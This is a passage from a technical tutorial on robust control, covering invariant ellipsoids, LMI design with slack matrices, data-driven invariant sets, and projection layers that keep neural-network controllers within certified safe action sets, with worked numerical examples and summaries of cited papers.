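The first term on the right comes from the current state and the second from the disturbance, and α sets their relative weights. *Globally Certified Invariant-Ellipsoid Control from Data* (Dinh, Dogadin and Peregudin, 2026) treats this relation as an equality, which gives the smallest ellipsoid for a given gain and α. For the running example with α = 0.5, the equality is Q = 0.5Q + 0.02, so Q = 0.04. The ellipsoid x²/Q ≤ 1 is then the interval of radius √0.04 = 0.2, the same band that the geometric series gave earlier.

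### Adding the limits and choosing α

The LMI so far contains no limits on the state or the input. On the ellipsoid, the largest value of a state combination cᵀx is √(cᵀQc). The limit |cᵀx| ≤ x_max therefore becomes cᵀQc ≤ x_max², which is already affine in Q. For an input limit |u| ≤ u_max, let k be the row of K that computes this input and y the matching row of Y. The limit holds on the whole ellipsoid if kQkᵀ ≤ u_max², and substituting k = yQ⁻¹ and applying the Schur complement gives

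```
[ Q    yᵀ      ]
[ y    u_max²  ]   ⪰ 0
```

With K = −0.7 and α = 0.5, the running example satisfies all three conditions for every Q from 0.04 to 1. The smallest Q gives the region where the state settles, and the largest gives the region where it may start. In several dimensions, Pordal and colleagues find the largest starting region by maximizing the logarithm of the determinant of Q, which grows with the ellipsoid's volume and keeps the problem convex.

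The solver cannot choose α along with Q, because their product appears in the LMI. A poor choice of α can make the certified interval smaller than necessary. For the weaker actuator with |u| ≤ 0.2, the largest invariant interval had radius 0.5. Solving the LMI with α = 0.8 gives exactly this interval, with K = −0.4. With α = 0.5 and the same plant, disturbance and limits, the largest radius the LMI can certify is 0.365.

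The best α also depends on the purpose. In *Static output-feedback control for uncertain systems under input saturation and persistent disturbance*, Lacerda and Peixoto (2026) use a parameter μ that plays the role of 1 − α. In their two-state example, increasing μ tightened the estimate of where the state settles but shrank the set of starting states, and they conclude that one cannot optimize both at once.

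Dinh and colleagues search for α in a way that proves how close the result is to the best one, whereas most designers simply try many values. They measure the size of the output ellipsoid by the sum of its squared semi-axes and compute a lower bound on this size for each interval of α. They then repeatedly split the most promising interval until the best design found is within a chosen tolerance of the overall lower bound. Their example is a vehicle whose state is its position and velocity, subject to an unknown acceleration of at most 1. After testing 92 values of α, they found a design with an ellipsoid of size 0.3056 and proved that no design of this kind has one smaller than 0.3046. This design keeps the position within about 0.20 of the target.

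This search took 307 milliseconds, or 59 with a faster equation solver in the inner step. An ordinary local search took about 10 milliseconds and found practically the same controller, so the longer search added only the proof in this example. Dinh and colleagues penalize large inputs but do not limit them, so their method does not replace the LMIs above when an actuator has a hard limit. *New Dualities in Linear Systems and Optimal Output Control under Bounded Disturbances* (2023) also avoids LMIs by deriving exact equations with fewer unknowns for the optimal gain.

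The S-procedure can accommodate other errors, each with its own weight. Pordal and colleagues design a controller for the attitude of a quadrotor, whose rotation follows a nonlinear law. They prove that the difference between this law and its linear approximation is at most γ times the angular velocity, where γ depends only on the largest permitted rotation and is about 0.26 for 60 degrees. Giving this error its own weight makes the condition less conservative than combining it with the wind, but it leaves two numbers to search over, which they do on a two-dimensional grid.

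### One ellipsoid for every model

When the plant is uncertain and (A, B) can lie anywhere in the convex hull of the vertices (A₁, B₁), …, (A_N, B_N), the simplest approach is to write the LMI for each vertex with the same Q and Y. Checking the vertices is again enough, because a weighted average of their LMIs gives the LMI for any model in the hull. The resulting gain works for all of these models, even if the model changes at every step.

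The designer has to use the same Q at every vertex because the gain is YQ⁻¹. A separate Q for each vertex would give separate gains, and the controller does not know which model is the true one. *Safe control design for uncertain linear systems under input saturation* gives this as the reason its matrix cannot depend on the uncertain parameters. In one of its examples, the mass, stiffness and friction of a mass on a spring may each differ by up to 50% from their nominal values, which gives eight vertices. The safe region is a disc, and the certified ellipse covers at most 71% of it. The paper describes this result as conservative and suggests that the single Lyapunov function may be the cause, but it does not test this by trying several.

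A small example shows how restrictive a common ellipsoid can be. Ignore disturbances, and suppose that a loop with two states has these two extreme models:

- Model 1: x₁⁺ = 1.5x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.
- Model 2: x₁⁺ = 0 and x₂⁺ = 1.5x₁.

Each model's state reaches zero in two steps. A constant mixture with weight θ on model 1 multiplies both states by 2.25θ(1 − θ) every two steps. This factor is at most 0.5625, so every constant mixture is stable too. But no single ellipsoid can be invariant for both models. Model 1 turns a point on the x₂ axis into a point 1.5 times as far out on the x₁ axis, so the ellipsoid must be at least 1.5 times as long in the x₁ direction as in the x₂ direction. Model 2 does the same with the axes swapped, so the ellipsoid would also have to be at least 1.5 times as long in the x₂ direction as in the x₁ direction, which is a contradiction.

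The common-Q test correctly rejects the loop if the plant can alternate between the two models, because the state then grows by a factor of 2.25 every two steps. But if the parameters are unknown and constant, like the mass of a finished machine, the loop is stable and the test still rejects it.

### How the slack matrix frees the ellipsoids

De Oliveira and colleagues avoided this in 1999 by no longer computing the gain from Q. In *Extended H2 And H∞ Norm Characterizations And Controller Parametrizations For Discrete-time Systems* (2002), De Oliveira, Geromel and Bernussou extended the idea from testing stability to designing controllers. They introduced a slack matrix G, which is square but need not be symmetric, and another unknown L, and computed the gain as K = LG⁻¹. All vertices share G and L, but each has its own matrix Q_i.

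The method relies on one inequality. For any G and any positive definite Q,

(G − Q)ᵀQ⁻¹(G − Q) ⪰ 0,

because the left-hand side is a matrix version of a square. Multiplying it out gives

G + Gᵀ − Q ⪯ GᵀQ⁻¹G.

Only the left side is affine in G and Q. For the scalars G = 3 and Q = 4, the left side is 2 and the right side is 2.25. The two sides are equal when G = Q.

The LMI for vertex i now becomes

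```
[ α(G + Gᵀ − Q_i)    0          (A_iG + B_iL)ᵀ ]
[ 0                  (1 − α)I   Eᵀ             ]   ⪰ 0
[ A_iG + B_iL        E          Q_i            ]
```

To see that it proves invariance, one can work back to the original condition:

1. Replace the top-left block by αGᵀQ_i⁻¹G. By the inequality above, this block is at least as large, so the whole matrix remains positive semidefinite.
2. Multiply the first block column by G⁻¹ and the first block row by its transpose. The inverse exists because the LMI forces G + Gᵀ to be at least Q_i, which is positive definite.
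3. The top-left block is now αQ_i⁻¹, and A_iG + B_iL has become A_i + B_iLG⁻¹, which is the closed loop A_i + B_iK.

This is the matrix that the first Schur complement produced, with P replaced by Q_i⁻¹. The ellipsoid xᵀQ_i⁻¹x ≤ 1 is therefore invariant for model i under K = LG⁻¹. The LMIs can be averaged because G and L are the same in all of them. For a model between the vertices, their weighted average gives an invariant ellipsoid whose matrix is the same weighted average of the Q_i. State limits apply to each Q_i separately. The LMI for the input limit uses G + Gᵀ − Q_i in place of Q and a row of L in place of y.

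If the designer sets G and every Q_i equal to one matrix Q, the new LMI becomes the old one. The slack matrix therefore cannot make the result worse for a given α, and it can succeed where a common Q fails. In the two-model example, G can be the identity matrix. Q₁ has 1.75 and 0.5 on its diagonal, so the first ellipsoid is long in the x₁ direction, and Q₂ has the same two numbers swapped. For model 1, the slack condition without disturbances (α = 1) reduces to 1.75 > 1.5²/(2 − 0.5) = 1.5, which is true, and model 2 gives the same numbers. The slack condition therefore proves that every constant mixture is stable, which no common Q could do.

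A slack matrix does not improve the guarantee for the scalar plant. With a between 1.1 and 1.3 and u = −0.7x, Q = 0.0625 and α = 0.6 satisfy the LMI at both ends of the range and give the radius of 0.25 found earlier. Separate values of Q for the two ends would not reduce this radius, because the guarantee has to cover the worst closed-loop coefficient, 0.6, and an interval has no shape to adapt to different models.

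### Constant and time-varying parameters

Separate ellipsoids make the guarantee harder to use. The engineer does not know which model is the true one, so a starting state is certified only if it lies in the ellipsoids of all possible models. Checking the vertex ellipsoids is enough, because a point that lies in all of them also lies in every ellipsoid between them. In a two-vertex example with a bounded disturbance, Lacerda and Peixoto obtain two ellipses with areas of about 22.0 and 25.5, then fit a single ellipse with an area of 18.9 inside both. An engineer comparing designs should use this last area, because the area of one vertex ellipse overstates the region from which the machine may start.

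A state that starts in the intersection may also leave it. In the two-model example, the point (0, 0.7) lies in both ellipsoids. Model 1 moves it to (1.05, 0), which is inside the first ellipsoid but outside the second. This is harmless if model 1 stays in force, because the next state is zero. But if the plant switches to model 2 and keeps alternating, the state moves to (0, 1.575), then to (2.36, 0), and grows without bound. The LMI with separate Q_i does not rule this out, because its proof assumes constant parameters.

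For parameters that vary with time, the energy-like function must decrease even when the model changes between steps. Peaucelle and Ebihara compare the conditions for constant and time-varying parameters in *Robust stability analysis of discrete-time systems with parametric and switching uncertainties*. The time-varying condition, which they trace to work by Daafouz and Bernussou in 2001, covers every ordered pair of vertices. In the LMI above, Q_i stays in the top-left block, Q_j goes in the bottom-right block, and the inequality must hold for all i and j. The next state then lies in every vertex ellipsoid whatever the next model is, so the intersection of the ellipsoids is an invariant set. The two-model example does not satisfy this condition, as it should not.

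Peaucelle and Ebihara show that slack matrices add nothing to the pairwise test when the loop's gain is already known and its matrices are affine in the uncertain parameters. In that case, they only make the problem larger. They are still useful in design, because they allow a single gain to be used while the Q_i differ.

Peaucelle and Ebihara also measured how much it helps to assume that the parameters are constant. Their example is a two-state system with parameters a, between 1 and 2, and b, between −0.5 and an upper limit β. They looked for the largest β for which stability can still be proved with the LMIs, then repeated the test on an enlarged model that also includes the equation for the next time step.

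| Parameter a | Parameter b | Largest β proved | Largest β with the enlarged model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| varying | varying | 0.811 | 0.847 |
| constant | varying | 0.890 | 0.903 |
| varying | constant | 0.827 | 0.854 |
| constant | constant | 0.981 | 0.995 |

The true limit for constant parameters is 1, so the enlarged model comes within half a percent of it. The true limit for varying parameters is unknown, so the gap between 0.811 and 0.981 may arise because the plant is less stable when its parameters vary, because the test is too cautious, or both.

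### How much a slack matrix gains in practice

*Dilated Matrix Inequalities for Control Design in Systems with Actuator Constraint* (Sajjadi-Kia and Jabbari, 2013) compares designs with and without slack matrices on a system with four states. ("Dilated" LMIs are LMIs enlarged by slack matrices.) A spring and a damper connect its two masses. The motor pushes one mass with a force of at most 8, and a disturbance of at most 5 pushes the other. The controller should keep the disturbance from moving the second mass, without reaching the motor's limit.

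The plant in this example is known exactly, so there are no vertices. The difficulty comes from three requirements: little amplification of the disturbance, an invariant ellipsoid, and an input within its limit everywhere on that ellipsoid. The conventional method uses one Lyapunov matrix for all three. The dilated version uses one Lyapunov matrix for the amplification and another for the ellipsoid and the input limit, with a shared slack matrix G so that both apply to the same gain.

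The conventional LMIs gave an upper bound of 1.304 on the amplification, and the dilated ones gave 0.835, 36% lower. Because these are only upper bounds, part of the improvement may come from a tighter proof rather than a better controller. The dilated LMIs, which are in continuous time here, also contain additional scalars that the solver can't optimize. When Sajjadi-Kia and Jabbari gave these scalars a common value, a simple search needed nine iterations. Letting them differ reduced the bound by only about 3% more, to 0.810, and took much more computation.

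This is one favorable example. The theory guarantees only that the bound will not get worse if the search over the scalars is good enough.

### Gains and sets computed directly from data

The LMIs above need the matrices A and B, or at least the vertices of a set that contains them. Data-driven methods use measurements instead. For the scalar plant, the earlier measurement 0.8a = 0.90 − w with |w| ≤ 0.1 gives (0.90 − 0.8a)² ≤ 0.01, a quadratic condition on the unknown a. The S-procedure turns quadratic conditions into LMIs, so we can also use it to require that the design work for every model the data allow.

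Seuret et al. prove that if the data constrain the unknown matrices through one quadratic matrix inequality of a suitable form, the designer can remove these matrices from the LMI by adding a single positive scalar. The new LMI has a solution exactly when the original inequality holds for every allowed model. For a linear plant, the substitution Y = KQ then works as before.

Mejari and Gupta (2023), in *Direct Data-Driven Computation of Polytopic Robust Control Invariant Sets and State-Feedback Controllers*, compute a polytope instead of an ellipsoid. The user chooses a basic shape, which fixes the number of faces, and the program finds the gain and a matrix **W** that stretches and tilts the shape. This **W** is not the disturbance set. Because the polytope is convex and the feedback is linear, it is enough to show that every corner moves to a point inside the polytope for every allowed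 disturbance and every model consistent with the data. Each combination of a corner and a pair of opposite faces has its own LMIs, and a hexagon has 18 such combinations. To make the conditions less conservative, they add slack matrices, using the same inequality as above with **W** in the role of G.

The test system is a double integrator, a simple model of position and velocity, with both states and the input limited to ±2 and disturbances of up to 0.1 on each state. The program uses only 20 recorded steps and the disturbance bound. A single optimization gives an invariant hexagon with an area of 8.31, out of 16 for the permitted square. Five rounds of refinement increase the area to 9.86.

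A comparable method that uses the exact A and B reached 9.50. A set that is invariant for all models consistent with the data is also invariant for the true model, so the model-based program must have failed to find a larger set. This suggests that differences of this size depend more on the algorithms than on the information available to them. Both data-driven runs used slack matrices, so the experiment does not show how much the slack matrices contributed.

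The choice of shape made a larger difference. In a second test using single optimizations, a parallelogram reached an area of 4.19, a hexagon 7.04 and an octagon 8.29. This hexagon and the earlier one with an area of 8.31 came from the same algorithm but used different basic shapes.

Mejari and Gupta do not measure the disturbances, so their guarantee, like the range for a in the scalar example, is only as reliable as the assumed bound on w. The recorded data must also vary enough to limit every entry of A and B, which one can check by computing the rank of the data matrix. The example by Dinh and colleagues also uses data, from 20 runs of eight steps, but requires exact measurements of the disturbances in those runs. With these measurements, the data determine the plant completely, but the method does not cover measurement errors.

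Slack matrices also help when the plant is random. Moussa and Peaucelle consider plants whose matrix entries fluctuate at random around uncertain average values. They guarantee a bound on the state's covariance, which measures its random spread, rather than a hard limit on the state. For a plant with n states and m inputs, an exact LMI for known averages can have up to n + n²(n + m) rows, while their version with slack matrices has 3n². With ten states and one input, that is 300 rows instead of up to 1,110. The smaller LMI is more conservative, and it contains a large matrix that the user must fix in advance. Moussa and Peaucelle suggest building this matrix either from zeros or from an initial guess of the gain.

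### Computational cost and remaining conservatism

All of this computation happens before the controller runs. At run time, the controller for a plant with four states and one input needs only four multiplications per step. The design problem can become large, however. For this plant with eight vertices, the common-Q method has 14 scalar unknowns in Q and Y, while using a slack matrix and separate Q_i raises the total to 100. The number of LMIs stays at eight if the parameters are constant but rises to 64, one for each ordered pair of vertices, if they vary. Ten independent uncertain parameters give 1,024 vertices and more than a million such pairs.

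Size also affects whether the solver can give an answer. In Peaucelle and Ebihara's example with two varying parameters, the direct formulation had 72 unknowns, and for β between 0.81090 and 0.81096 numerical problems stopped the solver before it could decide whether the LMIs had a solution. With an equivalent formulation that had 44 unknowns, the solver could decide this to the last digit of β. The enlarged model, which raised the proved β from 0.811 to 0.847, needed 480 unknowns and 1,536 rows instead of 64. Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2026) show in *LMI-Net* that a trained network can supply the solutions when an engineer must solve similar LMIs repeatedly for changing plants.

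If the LMI has no solution, the plant may still be controllable within its limits. The LMI may have failed because the value of α is wrong, or because the S-procedure has no suitable weights for a set that is in fact invariant. The ellipsoid may also fit the limits poorly. For example, the largest ellipse inside a square is a disc that covers 79% of the area. For constant parameters and a stability certificate that is quadratic in the state, Peaucelle and Ebihara attribute the remaining conservatism of the slack-matrix test solely to the requirement that G be the same for all models. This restriction is hard to avoid in design, because the common G keeps the gain the same for all models. Ramos and Peres (2001), in *A less conservative LMI condition for the robust stability*, reduce conservatism for constant parameters with a different set of conditions on the vertices.

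*Geometric control of algebraic systems* (2021) points out that some uncertain plants can be proved stable with a single quadratic Lyapunov function only if the feedback law is nonlinear, so an LMI that assumes u = Kx is conservative for them. A neural network is a nonlinear feedback law and could in principle keep such a plant safe in states where no linear gain can. An LMI for K will not certify those states, so a network that relies on the resulting certificate has to stay inside the smaller set that the LMI does certify.

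## How can a network's actions be kept within the robust guarantee?

Robust synthesis supplies a gain K and a certificate for the loop under u = Kx. The certificate usually holds for many other inputs too. If S is a robust invariant set, the proof only requires the state to stay in S at the next step under every allowed disturbance, and for most states in S a range of inputs achieves this. A network whose output always lies in that range keeps the guarantee, however complicated its response is.

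### The safe action set

For a plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ew, the safe action set at state x is

Ω(x) = { u in U : Ax + Bu + Ew lies in S for every w in W }.

In the running example, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, suppose S = [−1, 1]. To keep the next state in S despite the disturbance, the input must satisfy |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9. At x = 1 this requires −2.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.3, and the actuator limit |u| ≤ 1 raises the lower end, so Ω(1) = [−1, −0.3]. If the network outputs +0.2, the controller applies −0.3, the nearest safe input, but it would apply an output of −0.5 unchanged. At x = 0, any input in [−0.9, 0.9] is safe.

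This correction is a projection, which replaces a point outside a set with the closest point in it. It works only if the set Ω(x) is never empty. S is invariant under u = Kx, so Ω(x) contains Kx at every x in S. At x = 1, for example, Kx = −0.7 lies inside [−1, −0.3]. Because Kx is always in Ω(x), the projection never moves the proposal farther than its distance from Kx.

The range of safe actions available to the network depends on the actuator's strength. With the weaker actuator, |u| ≤ 0.2, the largest invariant interval was [−0.5, 0.5]. At the center of this interval, the network may use the actuator's full range, but at x = 0.5 the only safe action is −0.2, the strongest correction available.

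Projecting a network's actions may not preserve all the properties of Kx. Suppose that, with the original actuator, the network always outputs +1. Once the state is positive, the projection changes this to 0.9 − 1.2x, and every later state lies between 0.8 and 1. The state stays within its limit but never settles near zero, whereas u = −0.7x would bring it within 0.2 of zero. The projected network also leaves no margin, so a disturbance slightly larger than 0.1 can push the state past its limit.

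### A safe set from a Lyapunov function

To keep convergence as well, the designer can define the safe action set with a Lyapunov function. Donti and colleagues do this for the norm-bounded model described earlier, which in continuous time reads

ẋ = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. They look for a gain K and a function V(x) = xᵀPx that falls at a rate of at least λV, which makes the state converge exponentially. With Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ, as in the previous section, the condition becomes the LMI

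```
[ AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ + λQ + μGGᵀ    QCᵀ + YᵀDᵀ ]
[ CQ + DY                             −μI        ]   ⪯ 0
```

where μ is a positive unknown and ⪯ 0 means that the negative of the matrix is positive semidefinite. Among the solutions, they choose the one with the lowest quadratic cost on states and inputs. This gives the robust linear controller and also the matrix P that the network will use.

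The next step is to find every input that makes V fall fast enough at a given state. Along the plant's path,

V̇ = 2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) + 2xᵀPGw.

Only the last term contains the disturbance. It is largest when w points in the direction of GᵀPx and has the greatest permitted length, ‖Cx + Du‖. An input is therefore safe if

2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) + 2‖GᵀPx‖ ‖Cx + Du‖ ≤ −λxᵀPx.

For a fixed x, the inputs that satisfy this inequality form a convex set, so the nearest safe input is unique. The set contains Kx because K and P solve the LMI.

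If D = 0, the size of the error does not depend on the input. The condition is then linear in u and has the form ηᵀu ≤ ζ, with

η = 2BᵀPx and ζ = −xᵀ(2PA + λP)x − 2‖GᵀPx‖ ‖Cx‖.

The safe inputs lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the projection of a proposal û has the closed form

u = û − ReLU((ηᵀû − ζ)/ηᵀη) η.

ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, the same function that many networks use in their hidden layers. If the network proposes a safe input, the ReLU is zero and the input is unchanged. If the proposed input is unsafe, the formula moves it straight to the boundary of the set of safe inputs. If η = 0, the input has no effect on V̇ at that moment, and the LMI ensures that V falls fast enough anyway.

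For example, if ẋ = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.5|x|, V = x² and λ = 1, the formulas give η = 2x and ζ = −4x². At x = 1, an input is therefore safe if u ≤ −2. For a proposed input of −1, the ReLU equals (−2 + 4)/4 = 0.5, and the formula returns −1 − 0.5 × 2 = −2.

When D is not zero, the projection has no such formula, so Donti and colleagues compute it with an iterative solver. A polytopic model gives one linear condition for each vertex, so the projection becomes a quadratic program, a standard optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

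The network in their design outputs a correction to Kx, and the projection acts on the sum. Since the projection is differentiable almost everywhere, training can adjust the weights based on the input the plant receives after projection. The policy satisfies the decrease condition for any weights, including the random initial ones.

### What the simulations found

Donti and colleagues tested the method on five simulated systems. Two were synthetic plants with five states, three inputs and random matrices, with D zero in one and nonzero in the other. The others were a pole balanced on a cart, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and a microgrid with a battery and a solar inverter. They trained networks both with a planner that uses the true dynamics and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

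They then measured the average cost of 50 runs, first under the ordinary dynamics and then with an adversarial disturbance. For the adversarial runs, they trained a separate network against each controller. Every ten steps, it searched for disturbances within the bound that would maximize the cost over the next 40 steps. Each pair in the table below gives the planner's cost first and PPO's second, and lower is better.

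| System | Disturbance | Plain networks | Robust linear law | Projected networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, D = 0 | ordinary | 16 / 21 | 253 | 69 / 33 |
| | adversarial | both unstable | 1,009 | 1,111 / 2,321 |
| Synthetic, D ≠ 0 | ordinary | 15 / 82 | 199 | 69 / 80 |
| | adversarial | both unstable | 1,900 | 1,855 / 1,669 |
| Cart-pole | ordinary | 3.6 / 7.2 | 10.2 | 9.7 / 8.4 |
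| | adversarial | unstable / 172.1 | 42.2 | 50.0 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | ordinary | 2.5 / 7.7 | 13.8 | 11.0 / 8.3 |
| | adversarial | 545.7 / 137.6 | 64.8 | 25.7 / 26.5 |
| Microgrid | ordinary | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| | adversarial | both unstable | 0.99 | 7.68 / 8.91 |

Under ordinary conditions, every projected network had a lower cost than the robust linear law. The improvement was largest for the synthetic plant with D = 0, where the cost fell from 253 under the linear law to 69 and 33 under the two projected networks. The networks without projection usually had even lower costs, but most of them became unstable under the adversarial disturbance, while all the projected networks remained stable.

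Half of the projected networks' costs under attack were lower than the robust linear law's, and the rest were higher. On the microgrid, their costs were eight to nine times the linear law's. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that V decays but does not limit the cost. With D = 0, the safe set is also unbounded in one direction, so a network can satisfy the decrease condition with very large inputs that raise the cost. Training rewarded low cost only under ordinary disturbances.

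RARL, which trains a network against an adversary but provides no proof, produced networks that became unstable on both synthetic plants. Its networks stayed stable on the other three systems, and on the microgrid their cost under attack was 2.17, much lower than that of the projected networks. In a separate test with H∞ certificates, the plain networks also remained stable. The plain network trained with the planner had a cost of 112 under attack, compared with 147 and 158 for the projected networks. The projection is therefore worth using mainly where an unprotected network would fail, or where the engineer needs a proof that the network cannot fail.

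Computing time depends heavily on whether the closed form is available. For the synthetic plant with D = 0, the 50 test runs took 0.61 seconds with the plain planner-trained network and 0.73 seconds with the projected one. With D ≠ 0, the time rose from 0.62 to 15 seconds, and PPO training rose from under two hours to about 19 hours. A robust MPC method that solves LMIs at every step needed more than 800 seconds for the same test runs.

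### Gaps between the proof and the plant

The norm bound requires the disturbance to be zero at the target. In the microgrid experiment, demand must therefore exactly equal solar output whenever the voltage, frequency and generator deviations are all zero. No real grid has this property, so the theorem does not cover the disturbances that a real grid would face near its target.

The safe set also omits actuator limits. If the nearest safe input is −12 and the motor can deliver only −10, the motor applies −10 and the proof no longer holds. Clipping the projected input does not help, because the clipped input may lie outside the safe set. The designer has to include the limits in the set and then show again that it is never empty, for instance by verifying that Kx stays within the limits throughout the operating region.

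The third gap is that Donti and colleagues prove their result for inputs that change continuously but simulate the controllers in steps of 0.01 to 0.05 seconds. They chose the step for each system by trial, making it small enough to approximate continuous time but large enough for a run of useful length. In the scalar example above, the condition at x = 1 is u ≤ −2, so an input of −50 also satisfies it. This input is safe in continuous time because V falls very quickly at first, and the network can change the input before the state passes zero. But if the controller holds −50 for 0.05 seconds, the state overshoots to about −1.5, even with w = 0, and V rises from 1 to 2.3.

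A discrete-time safe action set avoids this problem because it restricts the state at the end of the step, which limits the input on both sides. But it does not restrict the state between sampling times. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, state their guarantee for the sampled system and note that it carries over to continuous time if the dynamics are smooth enough and the controller updates fast enough.

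### Closed-form maps into polytopes

The power-grid design in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2021) closes the first two gaps. It uses a discrete-time model with limits on the input and a disturbance that may never stop. Tabas and Zhang first compute a linear gain K and a polytope S that is robustly invariant under K, choosing both to make S as large as possible.

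The safe action set is then a polytope too. Suppose one face of S is the limit sᵀx ≤ h. The next state satisfies it for every disturbance if

sᵀ(Ax + Bu) ≤ h − (largest value of sᵀEw over W).

The last term does not depend on the state, so the designer can compute it once for each face before the controller runs. At run time, only linear inequalities in u remain. In the running example, the face x ≤ 1 gives 1.2x + u ≤ 1 − 0.1.

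One could project onto this polytope, but with several inputs that means solving an optimization problem at every step. Tabas and Zhang instead stretch a simple box to fit the polytope. The network's last layer keeps each of its outputs between −1 and 1, so the output v lies in a box around zero. The map then works as follows:

1. Subtract Kx from every safe input. The shifted set contains zero in its interior.
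2. Write the faces of the shifted set as Fᵢᵀδ ≤ gᵢ, where δ is the deviation from Kx, and compute γ(v), the largest of the ratios Fᵢᵀv/gᵢ. This is the factor by which the shifted set must grow or shrink for v to lie on its boundary.
3. Let ‖v‖∞ be the size of the largest entry of v, and apply u = Kx + (‖v‖∞/γ(v)) v. If v = 0, apply Kx.

In the running example at x = 1, Kx = −0.7 and the shifted set is [−0.3, 0.4]. For a network output of v = 0.5, the factor γ is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and the input is −0.7 + (0.5/1.25) × 0.5 = −0.5. Outputs of −1, 0 and 1 give inputs of −1, −0.7 and −0.3, so the box [−1, 1] maps onto the safe action set [−1, −0.3].

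The theorem requires the state to be in the interior of S because the map can fail on the boundary. With the weaker actuator and K = −0.4, for example, Kx is the only safe input at the boundary point x = 0.5, so the shifted set has no interior and the map fails. If the network outputs exactly 1 or −1, the worst disturbance could take the state to such a point. A smooth activation such as the hyperbolic tangent keeps the output strictly between these values, which keeps the next state strictly inside S, at least in exact arithmetic.

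Unlike a projection, this map also changes safe proposals. For example, a network output of 0.5 produces the input −0.5 at x = 1 but 0.45 at x = 0. Adding the map to a finished network would therefore alter its behavior everywhere, so an engineer has to train the network with the map in place.

Tabas and Zhang tested the method in simulation on a small grid with three generators, three controllable sources such as batteries, and three uncontrolled loads. The controller had to keep the generators' angles within 0.1 radians of their reference values. They trained a network for 200 episodes of five seconds each and compared it with the linear law Kx and with a network trained using a penalty for violations.

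The network with the map stayed within the limit throughout training and testing, and its total cost was lower than that of Kx in test runs with random loads. The penalized network exceeded the limit early in training and later learned to stay within it, but exceeded it again in a test. The network with the map stayed within the limit from the same starting point and under the same loads.

The comparison with Kx somewhat favors the network because Tabas and Zhang chose K to make S large, without regard to cost. A different linear gain might have had a lower cost on the same set. They also linearize the grid equations and suggest covering the resulting error with extra disturbances at every bus (a connection point of the grid), which would enlarge W and shrink the safe action sets.

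Computing S becomes harder as the number of state variables grows. Yun and colleagues avoid describing a large invariant set explicitly by simulating a backup controller from the current state into a small certified region. Their projection layer includes the actuator limits, and it kept a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables safe in all tests, but the method assumes that the dynamics are known exactly and free of disturbances. The next section covers this form of planning ahead.

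### Learning through a projection

A projection can slow down learning because it can map different unsafe proposals to the same action. At x = 1 in the running example, proposals of 0.2 and 0.9 both become −0.3 and earn the same reward. A small change in either proposal doesn't change the reward, so the gradient is zero and the network does not learn that, for example, −0.6 might be better. With several inputs, projecting onto one flat boundary removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to that boundary, but projecting onto a corner of the safe set removes more of the gradient.

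*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect action aliasing and compares two ways of training. In one, the projection is a layer of the network and gradients pass through it. In the other, the projection is part of the simulated environment, and the learning algorithm learns its effect from experience. The paper proves that the best achievable performance is the same in both cases. For a class of algorithms that choose actions at random and estimate only the value of states, the individual training updates are also identical.

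The difference appears with deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. Markgraf and colleagues trained them on four simulated tasks: a pendulum, a quadrotor, navigation around obstacles, and the heating of a building. For the pendulum and the quadrotor, they used robust invariant sets to define the safe actions. On every task except the pendulum, the version with the projection in the environment clearly did better, and several runs with the projection layer failed to converge. An imperfect estimate of the reward may help the environment version, because the estimate can slope slightly where the true reward is flat.

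The usual remedy is to penalize the distance between the proposed and the projected action, which pushes proposals toward the safe set even where the reward is flat. A penalty on the current step alone can bring a proposal to the boundary but no farther. Markgraf and colleagues therefore also train a second value estimate that predicts future penalties, which can draw proposals into the interior. The value estimate worked better on tasks where the safest action was often also the most useful one, while the simpler penalty worked better for navigation, where the best route passes close to the obstacles. With one of these remedies, the layer matched or outperformed the environment version, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

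The polytope map does not cause aliasing, because different network outputs always give different control inputs. Its gradient can still become very small if the last activation is close to 1 or −1.

An engineer could also avoid the problem by training an ordinary network and adding the projection layer afterwards. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) reports tests of this on a simulated drone that learned to fly through mazes by imitating an MPC controller. On unfamiliar mazes, adding the layer prevented the wall contacts that had occurred with the same weights, but fewer flights reached the goal. When training data were limited, a network trained with the layer reached the goal more often than one with the layer added only after training. The layer protects both networks, but one trained without it has not learned how to continue after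 a correction.

### Several constraints at once

The one-line ReLU formula applies to a single linear condition. Applying it to several conditions in turn can fail, because correcting the input for one can violate another. Suppose the safe inputs satisfy u₁ ≥ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0, and the network outputs (0, 1). The first condition already holds. Projecting onto the second gives (−0.5, 0.5), which violates the first. Projecting back onto the first gives (0, 0.5), which violates the second. The nearest input that satisfies both is (0, 0).

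*PoSafeNet* (2026) combines several projections in sequence, each computed with the ReLU formula. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) instead computes several candidate projections and keeps those that satisfy all the conditions. Both methods need the designer to supply the conditions, and they can find a safe input only where one exists.

Projections also make the controller less smooth. In the running example, if the network proposes 0.2 at every state, the applied input is constant up to x = 0.583 and then falls with a slope of −1.2. A single kink is harmless. But Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025) point out in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* that, with several conditions, the exact solution of the quadratic program can jump between neighboring states. A digital controller may then switch rapidly back and forth.

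Mestres and colleagues propose a smooth controller that minimizes a function which grows without bound toward the edges of the set of safe inputs. For the limits −1 and −0.3 at x = 1, the controller gives an input of about −0.60, well inside the set. Computing the minimum at every step takes time, so they train a network to approximate it. The same network works for any plant with the same number of inputs and conditions, whatever its number of states. But the approximation may violate the conditions. Adding a projection layer restores the guarantee but may reintroduce kinks in the controller.

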